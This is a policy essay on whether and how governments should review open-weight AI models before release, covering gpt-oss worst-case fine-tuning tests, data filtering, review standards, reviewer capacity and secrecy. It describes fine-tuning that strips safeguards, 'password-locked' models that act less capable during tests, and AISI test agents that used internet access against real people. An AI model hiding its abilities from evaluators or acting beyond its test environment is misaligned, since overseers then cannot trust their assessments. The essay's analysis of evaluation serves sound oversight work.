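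A voluntary review is most likely to miss the developers who worry about what it would find. In the worked example, mandatory review of open weights adds 8.64 units of value per model. If review is voluntary, and every developer of a safe model takes part but only half of the developers of dangerous ones do, the gain falls to about 1.9 units, even if the reviewer can refuse the models submitted to it. The safe models are still delayed and may be wrongly refused, while half of the dangerous ones are never checked.

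A voluntary system also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that waits a month can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A mandate would apply the same delay to both. People who might die in an attack that uses a released model have no say in its release, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a different product. This justifies compulsory review more strongly for models than for most drugs, whose main risks fall on the patients who take them.

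In June, the government stopped one company's models and delayed another's without a public standard. A statute could replace this informal power with published criteria, a deadline and a right to go to court, which should appeal even to people who distrust regulators.

Opponents can reply that a law would make the power permanent without preventing its abuse. An official who can block a model can also demand changes to how it answers political questions, or speed up approval of a friend's product. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House choosing the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Published criteria would help, but the FDA's priority vouchers and the firing of an NRC commissioner show that a legal standard doesn't keep politics out of a regulator's decisions. It is also unclear whether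 the Constitution would allow the government to require a licence to publish weights.

Opponents also doubt that a mandate would keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which do not need American permission to release them. As the worked example showed, review stops being worthwhile if another developer is likely enough to publish an equally harmful substitute. A mandate that mostly delayed American open models would not make the world safer, and it would leave researchers, hospitals and small businesses more dependent on foreign models or on a few large hosts.

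Tests for catastrophic misuse are still new, and nobody knows how to run the review well yet. If a law required such tests today, the government could certify a dangerous model as safe, or block a harmless one because a flawed test made it look dangerous. Voluntary testing lets the government improve its methods before a mistake can stop a release.

For hosted models, the case against a general mandate is fairly strong. The government can test them by agreement and, as Anthropic's case showed, have them taken offline in an emergency, though it should have to follow a published procedure. The case for a mandate is better for open weights that pass a threshold of dangerous capability, because the emergency power is useless after release and the voluntary framework doesn't call for developers to submit them. A mandate's value would depend mainly on how well a reviewer could recognize such a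 model and how long it would take someone not subject to the rules to publish an equivalent, both of which are still uncertain.

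## What would a reviewer of open weights have to test?

A reviewer of open weights would have to test what a capable user could turn the model into, because the developer can't control what people do with their copies. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model this way in 2025, so a method exists. It is harder to decide how much danger is acceptable. A model that passes today's tests may also become more dangerous as people build better tools for it.

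### The unit of review

The FDA approves a molecule that is the same in every pharmacy, but an AI model can change after release. A reviewer could test the weights as the developer ships them, every fine-tuned version that anyone makes, or the weights together with surrounding software, such as a web browser that the model can operate.

Reviewing every version of an open-weight model is impractical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Few of these people would apply for permission. Reviewing only the shipped weights is practical but misses the versions that matter most. Tools also change too quickly for a reviewer to approve each combination of model and tool.

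A reviewer could reasonably test the original weights together with the changes a specified user could make. The reviewer might assume a user with $1 million to spend on computing and access to the usual tools. Someone who modified the model within that budget wouldn't need a separate review, because the original tests would have covered the change. A company that spent $5 million training the model further on biology would have to apply for a new review. The budget should count all the work anyone has done on the weights since their last full review. Otherwise, a series of small changes could add up to a large one, as happened with hip implants under substantial equivalence.

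Most open models do not need any of these tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ widely in capability and risk, and argues against evaluating them all as one category.

### Why hosted models face a different test

A reviewer can reasonably test a hosted model with its safeguards on, including filters on questions and answers, and see whether attackers get past them. If the reviewer misses something, the developer can still fix it after release. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version.

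A developer can supply filters with open weights, but users don't have to run them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo that change, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A reviewer therefore learns little about the risk of releasing the weights by checking whether the released model refuses dangerous requests.

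*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recommends testing a model with whatever methods its users will have, which for an open release include fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend that concern begin at a lower level of dangerous capability for open weights than for hosted models, because a host's safeguards reduce some of the risk.

Hosted weights can still become public if someone steals them, so the reviewer of a very dangerous hosted model should also check how well the developer protects the weights.

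### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Previously, developers of open models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the shipped model refused unsafe requests.

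The team trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained other copies to do as well as possible at biology or hacking. The biology copy could search the web, and the hacking copy practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which made it a useful reference point. In biology, a model at the High level would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

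One test required long answers to questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human experts' benchmark of roughly 20%. A reviewer who saw only the released model's score would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge. But the fine-tuned copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

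The biology copy scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most of the tests, at least one rival open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without extra training or web search. The team used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so these scores differ slightly from those OpenAI published for the released model.

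SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned copies scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web search.

The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software, but probably not for one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

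OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models.

The study is a good precedent for what a reviewer should do, but OpenAI both designed the tests and decided whether to release the model. SecureBio's tests and comments from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided only a partial check. The comparison with o3 also made gpt-oss look closer to the frontier than it was, since by July 2025 OpenAI was treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology.

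The results could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's training data was fairly small and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might draw more capability from gpt-oss than the company did. But the team didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes them look weaker than they are and exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly reflects the field in 2025, identify gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

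### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning takes little effort when it only brings out what a model learned in earlier training. A developer can make misuse harder by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has to train the model on the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which is small by current standards. Their filter flagged documents containing certain biological terms. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The stricter version removed about 8% of the main training documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

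The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, but about as badly as random guessing on one form of a biology test. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of related biology. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

A well-funded attacker could train for many more than 10,000 steps. Finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the fairly harmless dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool, and no defence that the researchers tried withstood every attack. The experiments also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from laboratory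 work.

OpenAI had less success with a weaker filter, which cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. The model still scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough of them for a proper comparison. The researchers also expect filtering to be more difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for open weights but expensive at scale and prone to errors.

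The method in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) may be the most promising successor. It combines data filtering with training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject, and was tested using medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. The trade-off with the model's other abilities improved as the models grew, but the method still needs testing on models large enough to worry a reviewer.

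Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data, which consists of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering, and aims to measure how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability. It also cites evidence that filtering works better in larger language models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

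*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with a closed model could give the public a version trained on filtered data and trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered model's weights and host the full model. The reviewer should still fine-tune the filtered model and test it with a search tool, because a developer's description of its filter isn't evidence that the filter worked.

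### Four standards applied to one model

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a hypothetical model called Heron. A 100-point test measures how much a model helps a novice with dangerous biology. Heron scores 2 as shipped, because it refuses to help, but 62 after someone spends $20,000 on fine-tuning. The most capable model whose weights are already public scores 58 after the same fine-tuning.

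If the reviewer tests only the shipped version, Heron easily passes. If the reviewer tests the fine-tuned version, the verdict depends on the standard.

Under an absolute limit, no developer may publish weights that score above a certain level, whatever other models are available. With a limit of 50, the reviewer refuses Heron. Developers can plan for such a limit, and it doesn't loosen as competitors publish more dangerous models. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, but they note that nobody has yet set thresholds specific to open weights. Refusing Heron may, however, protect few people when attackers can already download a model that scores 58.

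An added-risk standard compares a model with those other weights. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. If the reviewer allows an increase of up to 5 points over the best public weights, Heron passes, but it then becomes the baseline. If four more releases each add 4 points, the best public weights will score 78, although no release broke the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

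A reviewer following the FDA's approach would weigh benefits against risks. Suppose that Heron would bring 30 units of benefit and its extra skill would add 20 units of expected harm. If people would get 24 of those 30 units from existing open models anyway, Heron would add only 6, and the reviewer should refuse it. If Heron were much cheaper to run or worked in languages that other models handle badly, its added benefit could exceed 20 and the decision would change. The decision might also change if Heron's dangerous skill were hacking, because defenders could use it to find flaws in their own systems. This standard covers everything that matters, but it requires estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

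The reviewer could also ask the developer for a safety case. If the developer must show that Heron's weights wouldn't give a novice substantial help, the score of 62 disproves the claim. If the developer must show only that Heron adds little to what novices can already get, the comparison with 58 supports the claim, and Heron might pass. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the reviewer still has to choose what the developer must prove. *Certified Safe* suggests setting out the argument as a tree, in which smaller claims and their evidence support the main claim, so that reviewers can find the weak points.

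| Standard, applied after fine-tuning | Verdict on Heron | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score of no more than 50 | Refuse | A limit of at least 62 |
| No more than 5 points above public weights | Approve | A tolerance below 4 points |
| Added benefit greater than added harm | Refuse | More than 20 units of added benefit |
| Safety case that Heron gives novices no substantial help | Refuse | Letting the developer argue only that Heron adds little |

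For the most serious harms, an absolute limit is the best starting point because it requires the fewest guesses about the rest of the world. The reviewer could allow an exception when equally dangerous weights are already public and widely used. Weights approved under an exception shouldn't be a benchmark for the next applicant, or the limit would gradually lose its effect.

### When a pass is misleading

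A reviewer knows a model has a dangerous ability if it helps a tester do something dangerous, but can't rule the ability out if it doesn't help, because the testers may have failed to bring it out.

Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even a danger that everyone expects is difficult to measure safely. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how a model would perform on the real task. Results also depend on the number of attempts, since a model that usually fails a hacking puzzle may solve it on the hundredth try.

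A model may also behave well during tests and differently in use. Carpenter and Ezell raise the concern that training could encourage this in advanced models, and a dishonest developer could do it on purpose. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which act less capable than they are unless the user includes a password. It compares the risk of such deception with Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal. The company had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and regulators found out when an employee defied instructions and told them.

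Unlike a reviewer who can only send questions to a hosted model, one who has the weights can fine-tune the model to draw out hidden abilities and study its internal workings for signs that its answers are misleading. Neither method is guaranteed to work. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, researchers had mostly studied the internal workings of small models, and it was uncertain how much this could reveal about large ones.

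Published weights don't change, but the tools around them improve. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology copy came from web search and from no longer refusing requests. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which immediately made existing models more capable by getting them to work through problems in steps. It recommends regularly retesting approved models with the latest tools. If a model with open weights did badly on a retest, the reviewer could only warn people.

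The reviewer therefore needs to leave a margin below the limit. On the scale used for Heron, a model that scored 40 after fine-tuning would be within a limit of 50. If better tools raised its score by 10% a year, it would exceed the limit in about two years and four months. Better defences could offset some of the added risk, which is why Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their risk assessment. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days, while new vaccines take much longer, so the margin should probably be wider for biology than for hacking.

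### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* proposes that developers get approval before training a model and again before deploying it. The scheme draws heavily on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to models whose developers plan to use more than 10^26 calculations in training, and a new Federal AI Administration in the Department of Energy would run the process.

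Before training, the developer submits the model's design, its training data and a timetable. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, and shows that it can keep the work safe and protect the weights from theft. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and decides whether training may begin.

The developer then tests the partly trained model at the agreed points. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may need stronger security. The board can pause training in extreme cases, for example if a model matches the best existing ones when training is only a third complete. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on what the finished model must achieve and which tests will show it. Training takes months, so this work needn't add much delay.

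After training, the developer runs the tests and submits the results. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and may add private ones. *Certified Safe* suggests not telling the developer which tests the regulator will repeat. Approval covers only a particular kind of deployment, so an open release has its own requirements. If the developer has to change the model to meet a requirement, it must repeat a large, representative sample of its earlier tests.

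The first approval, before training, is useful for open weights because a thief could publish the weights before the regulator had judged the finished model. It also lets the developer learn the requirements before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. But nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the decision then should depend mainly on security and on whether the testing plan is sound. *Certified Safe* accepts that a new regulator might begin with approval before release and add approval before training later.

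After deployment, the scheme relies on repeated tests, incident reports, inspections and the power to suspend approval. None of these would undo an open release, so the final review of an open-weight model would have to be stricter than that of a hosted model.

### What could defeat the scheme

*Certified Safe* lists 13 difficulties and rates how solvable 12 of them are. It rates three as fairly easy to solve, including the burden on small companies, which the government could reduce with subsidies. It rates four as uncertain: fraudulent test results, neglected safety measures, the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of quantifying risk. The FAA can require a space company to show that a launch has an expected casualty count of no more than 0.0001 from debris and similar hazards, but AI developers lack the failure data needed for a comparable probabilistic risk assessment.

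The remaining five difficulties could defeat the scheme without much more work.

- Regulators don't know how to write a complete list of requirements. The FAA can specify that an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, because it knows what passengers will need. There is no equivalent list for a general-purpose model.
- Even with such a list, developers would need reliable tests to show that a model met each requirement.
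- A company could secretly use an unapproved model internally, or substitute a different model for the approved one.
- Review could delay American developers enough to cost the country its lead in AI.
- A fixed threshold of computing power becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that abilities costing over $150 million at the time would cost about $1 million by 2028, and less than $100,000 before 2030.

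With open weights, substituting a different model after approval is hard to hide, because anyone can compare the published files with the ones the regulator approved. But a review threshold of 10^26 training calculations is a bigger problem, because someone who starts with public weights can skip most of the training and could add a dangerous ability with a tiny fraction of that computation. The regulator could respond by using computing power only to decide which developers must notify it, then giving each model a short test of dangerous capabilities to decide whether it needs a full review. That would also catch a small but dangerous model, provided the notification threshold were low enough.

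## Who would review the weights, how fast, and under what secrecy?

To find out what an attacker could turn a model into, a reviewer needs the weights, plenty of computing power, and specialists who can fine-tune the model. The US government's main civilian testing center can afford few such specialists, and under the voluntary framework officials get at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The reviewer also has to keep the weights from leaking.

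### Four possible reviewers

CAISI is the obvious choice to review weights because it already tests leading models by agreement with their developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The think tank IFP puts its fiscal 2026 budget at about $15 million by also counting part of a government technology loan. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the entire $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, leaving nothing for computing power or managers.

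Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. It has more than 100 technical staff by its own count, and it spends about $80 million a year, judging from ABC News' comparison of the two budgets. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they trained their models.

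Both governments have trouble competing for staff. Apart from its senior leaders, the British institute pays at most £145,000, or about $195,000, and IFP assumes almost the same salary in its estimate for CAISI. Some of the institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what they call a government "tour of duty". They will eventually leave, and a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it. The institute's co-founder, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, at considerable cost to himself. A regulator would need rules on reviewers' future jobs as well as on their shares.

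The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and keeping secrets. Its total staff and budget are classified. Under the order, its director decides which models are covered, while the Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's parent institute only has to be consulted on that part of the work. This suits a benchmark that measures only cyber capabilities, but the NSA has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

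Private evaluators such as SecureBio and METR, which worked on or commented on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, can examine only what a developer lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, not just of individual models. Such assessment would also be useful when reviewing weights, because refusing a release achieves little if the developer can't protect the weights from theft. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) urged the administration to include independent research organizations and academics in its oversight, alongside experts from the leading companies.

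| Reviewer | Technical staff | Money per year | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 43 at most on its current budget | About $15 million | None; it tests by agreement |
| NSA | Classified | Classified | Its director decides which models are covered, but the order gives no veto |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | About $80 million | None; it tests by agreement |
| Private evaluators | Varies | Fees, grants or donations | None, unless Congress licenses them |

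*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) compares a government reviewer with the licensed private verifiers that some bills in Congress propose. Private verifiers might work faster than an agency and would be harder for the White House to pressure, but they would have more trouble getting classified information. They might also become rubber stamps, because the developers they audit would pay them. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a common fund.

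The original FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. That may be quick enough for a hosted model, but a developer releasing open weights could publish them in the meantime unless the law already barred release.

### What would enough capacity cost?

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked of it. The president's budget requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Sexton wants at least $100 million. Running a benchmark is only part of the expense. Evaluators also have to try different tools to bring out a model's abilities, then read hundreds of pages of output to check whether the model solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed.

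As a rough estimate, suppose that a full review of an open-weight model takes ten specialists two months, and that the reviewers spend $1 million on computing to imitate an attacker with that budget. At IFP's rate the staff would cost about $580,000, so each review would cost about $1.6 million. CAISI's current budget would pay for nine reviews a year if it did nothing else. Finding ten qualified people for each review would be harder than funding it, since a developer that had spent hundreds of millions on training could easily afford a $1.6 million fee, which is less than half of what the FDA charges for a drug application.

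### CAISI and the White House

In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A year earlier, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had asked CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

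There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed ranking of models by hacking skill would help criminals choose one. But stopping the reports altogether prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in CAISI's tests and anyone from telling whether it treats companies equally. A regulator could publish its verdict, its main reasons and the kinds of test it ran, but withhold details that would help an attacker, much as the FDA withholds trade secrets.

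CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of CAISI's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

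Being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention, but it would also make staff less free to refuse a model from a company he likes or approve one from a company he is fighting with. This matters less while CAISI only gives advice. Before giving CAISI a veto, Congress should give the agency's director a fixed term and require written reasons for any decision that overrules the technical staff.

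### Who tests first?

In April the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. By September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as a first. Later that month the national cyber director's office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

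The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

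A short American head start is defensible for a hosted model that the developer will release gradually. But with open weights, British and American hospitals and banks would face attackers using the model on the same day. Two teams are also more likely than one to notice a dangerous ability, and working simultaneously would add little delay. CAISI has good reason to want help from the British institute, which has several times CAISI's budget.

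### One agency and a secret threshold

The NSA director helps set the classified threshold for covered models and then decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than having the NSA both set the threshold and apply it. Regulators often do both. The FDA tells companies what evidence it wants from a trial and then judges the trial, but companies can read its guidance, and outside experts often see the data. If the NSA set its threshold badly, or moved it after seeing whose model would be caught, nobody outside the government could tell.

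The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centers. These organizations, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements that limit their outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorize cloud services that outside assessors have checked. The federation also proposes that the government publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". That choice matters more since July, when CNBC's sources said the administration had begun deciding who gets early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

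The federation concedes that assessors would add time and cost, but says this is manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. At IFP's rate, 20 full-time assessors would cost about $7 million a year, nearly half of CAISI's budget. They would add little delay if they tested the model at the same time as the agency, but could use up most of the 30 days if they had to wait for the agency to finish.

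Assessors who are independent of developers wouldn't necessarily be independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar research center at the Commerce Department. Assessors from that center would have a different sponsor and might find it easier to disagree with the NSA. Either arrangement would at least produce a written technical opinion that officials would have to justify ignoring.

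### How long do tests take?

Evaluators publish few figures on how long their work takes. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have started testing before the announcement. Its attack team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips.

Those results are fast, but they don't show that a reviewer could clear a model in a week. A team that breaks a safeguard in six hours can stop there, but a team that fails has to try other methods before concluding that the safeguard works. A review of open weights also involves collecting training material, fine-tuning several copies, and repeating the attempts that go wrong.

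Releases come so quickly that a long review of one model may not finish before the next appears. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 88 days later, on 22 September. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6 that began on 26 June would have finished two days after the newer models appeared. A 30-day review would have taken about a third of the time between the releases.

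This helps explain why the White House cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30. It had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The earlier worked example can show when this cut is worthwhile. If a 90-day delay loses 2 units of value, a 30-day review saves about 1.3. Hurried reviewers will presumably miss more dangerous models. With open weights, each extra percentage point missed loses about 0.19 units, so the shorter review is better only if the share missed rises from 30% to no more than about 37%. For a hosted model, the share could rise to about 69% before the longer review became better. The cut is therefore easy to defend for the hosted models that the framework reportedly covers, but it would be a risky precedent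 for open weights, where reviewers have more to test.

An approval regime should also have at least two qualified testing sites, so that reviews can continue if one has to stop. In August the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its evaluations only around 1 October. The institute was right to stop, but if it had been the only body able to approve releases, the pause would have held up every model that needed those tests.

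### A timetable for one open-weight model

Suppose a developer submits finished weights, its own test results and a safety case. A reviewer could aim for a decision in 60 days.

| Stage | Days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1–5 | The reviewer records a hash of the files, checks that the application is complete and runs a short test of dangerous capabilities |
| Modified-weight tests | 6–40 | Specialists fine-tune copies, add tools such as web search, and repeat a sample of the developer's tests |
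| Developer's reply | 41–50 | The developer sees the main findings and can correct errors or offer new evidence |
| Decision | 51–60 | People who didn't run the tests check the findings, and the reviewer gives a decision with reasons |
| Appeal | 61–90 | If the developer appeals, a separate panel reconsiders a refusal while the weights stay unpublished |

Most open models would leave the process at the screening stage, because they would score far below the threshold. The regulator should also return incomplete applications at that stage, which would avoid a late refusal like Oklo's. The modified-weight tests get the most time because they are the hardest to predict. The exact lengths are guesses, and the regulator should revise them after its first few reviews.

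The reviewer could extend the tests once, by up to 30 days, if it explained in writing what it still needed to learn. If the developer had already met the safety conditions for hosting, it could offer the model from its own servers throughout the review. Customers would then get many of the model's benefits, though hospitals that wanted to run it privately would not.

Developers will appeal against refusals, but nobody has the same incentive to appeal against an approval. People who might be harmed by a dangerous release won't know about the decision in time. The second group of reviewers therefore has to represent the public, as lawyers represent the developer, and should examine approvals especially closely.

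### The weights, the methods and the results

The order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property during the 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned developers that the details had yet to be negotiated. A reviewer of an open-weight model would have three different things to protect.

The weights need the strongest protection until the reviewer reaches a decision. If the reviewer approves the model, the developer will publish the weights anyway. If the reviewer refuses, it has to protect its copy for as long as it keeps it, so it should delete the weights once any appeal is over and keep only the hash to recognize the model if someone publishes it later.

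The developer's methods include its training data, code and unpublished techniques. These stay valuable after an open release, since developers often publish weights without them. A leak would mostly help competitors, but it could also help others build a dangerous model. The reviewer can limit this risk by asking only for what it needs. To judge a data filter, for example, the reviewer needs to know what the filter removed and can test the resulting model, but it may not need the rest of the training recipe.

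Test results can be dangerous even if the model passes. A reviewer may have discovered which training data made the model better at biology, or collected a working set of instructions for a weapon. The British team once got a chatbot to provide a recipe for anthrax, and The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot. The reviewers' notes would save a lot of work for an attacker who could download the model. The reviewer should keep these notes secret from most of its own staff, and show the developer only what it needs in order to reply.

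### Interface, premises or copy

Each way of giving reviewers access to a model exposes different secrets.

| Access | What reviewers can check | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Through an interface | Answers to questions, safeguards, and fine-tuning if the developer offers it | Someone could use the model until the developer cut off access |
| On the developer's premises | Full fine-tuning and the model's internal workings, on machines the developer may control | The developer could learn the reviewers' secret tests; the weights gain no new storage site |
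| With a copy | Everything above, including classified tests, without the developer watching | Anyone could get the weights, with no way to recall them |

Access through an interface works reasonably well for reviewing a hosted model, because customers will use it the same way. It isn't enough for open weights, because reviewers can't modify the model to remove its safeguards or be sure they are testing the version the developer plans to publish. The developer can also record the reviewers' questions and prepare for them next time.

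Testing on the developer's premises solves much of this without creating another copy of the weights elsewhere. The reviewers can fine-tune the weights and check the files against the recorded hash. But the developer may still be able to watch the tests or interfere with them. Reviewers could bring their own computers, disconnected from any network, into a locked room at the company, although large models need more hardware than anyone can easily carry in. Classified questions would still be a problem, because most company buildings aren't cleared to hold them.

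Reviewers who hold a copy of the weights can work without depending on the developer, but the copy gives thieves another target. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of leaking. If the developer plans to release the weights openly, a leak adds to the danger only when the reviewers would have refused a dangerous model, since the developer would publish the others anyway. If reviewers normally catch 70% of dangerous models, holding a copy is worthwhile if it raises that rate by at least 0.7 percentage points. This threshold doesn't depend on how much harm the models would do.

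That is a fairly strong case for giving the reviewer a copy when the developer plans to publish the weights, provided the reviewer can keep the risk of a leak that low. The case is weaker for a hosted model, because a leak would release weights the developer never meant to share. A sensible arrangement for open weights would be to keep a single copy on an isolated system at a secure government site, with two people present whenever anyone opens the files. Private evaluators could work there instead of receiving their own copies.

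### Can a developer appeal against a secret test?

Outsiders have learned little about the federal criteria. In September, after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

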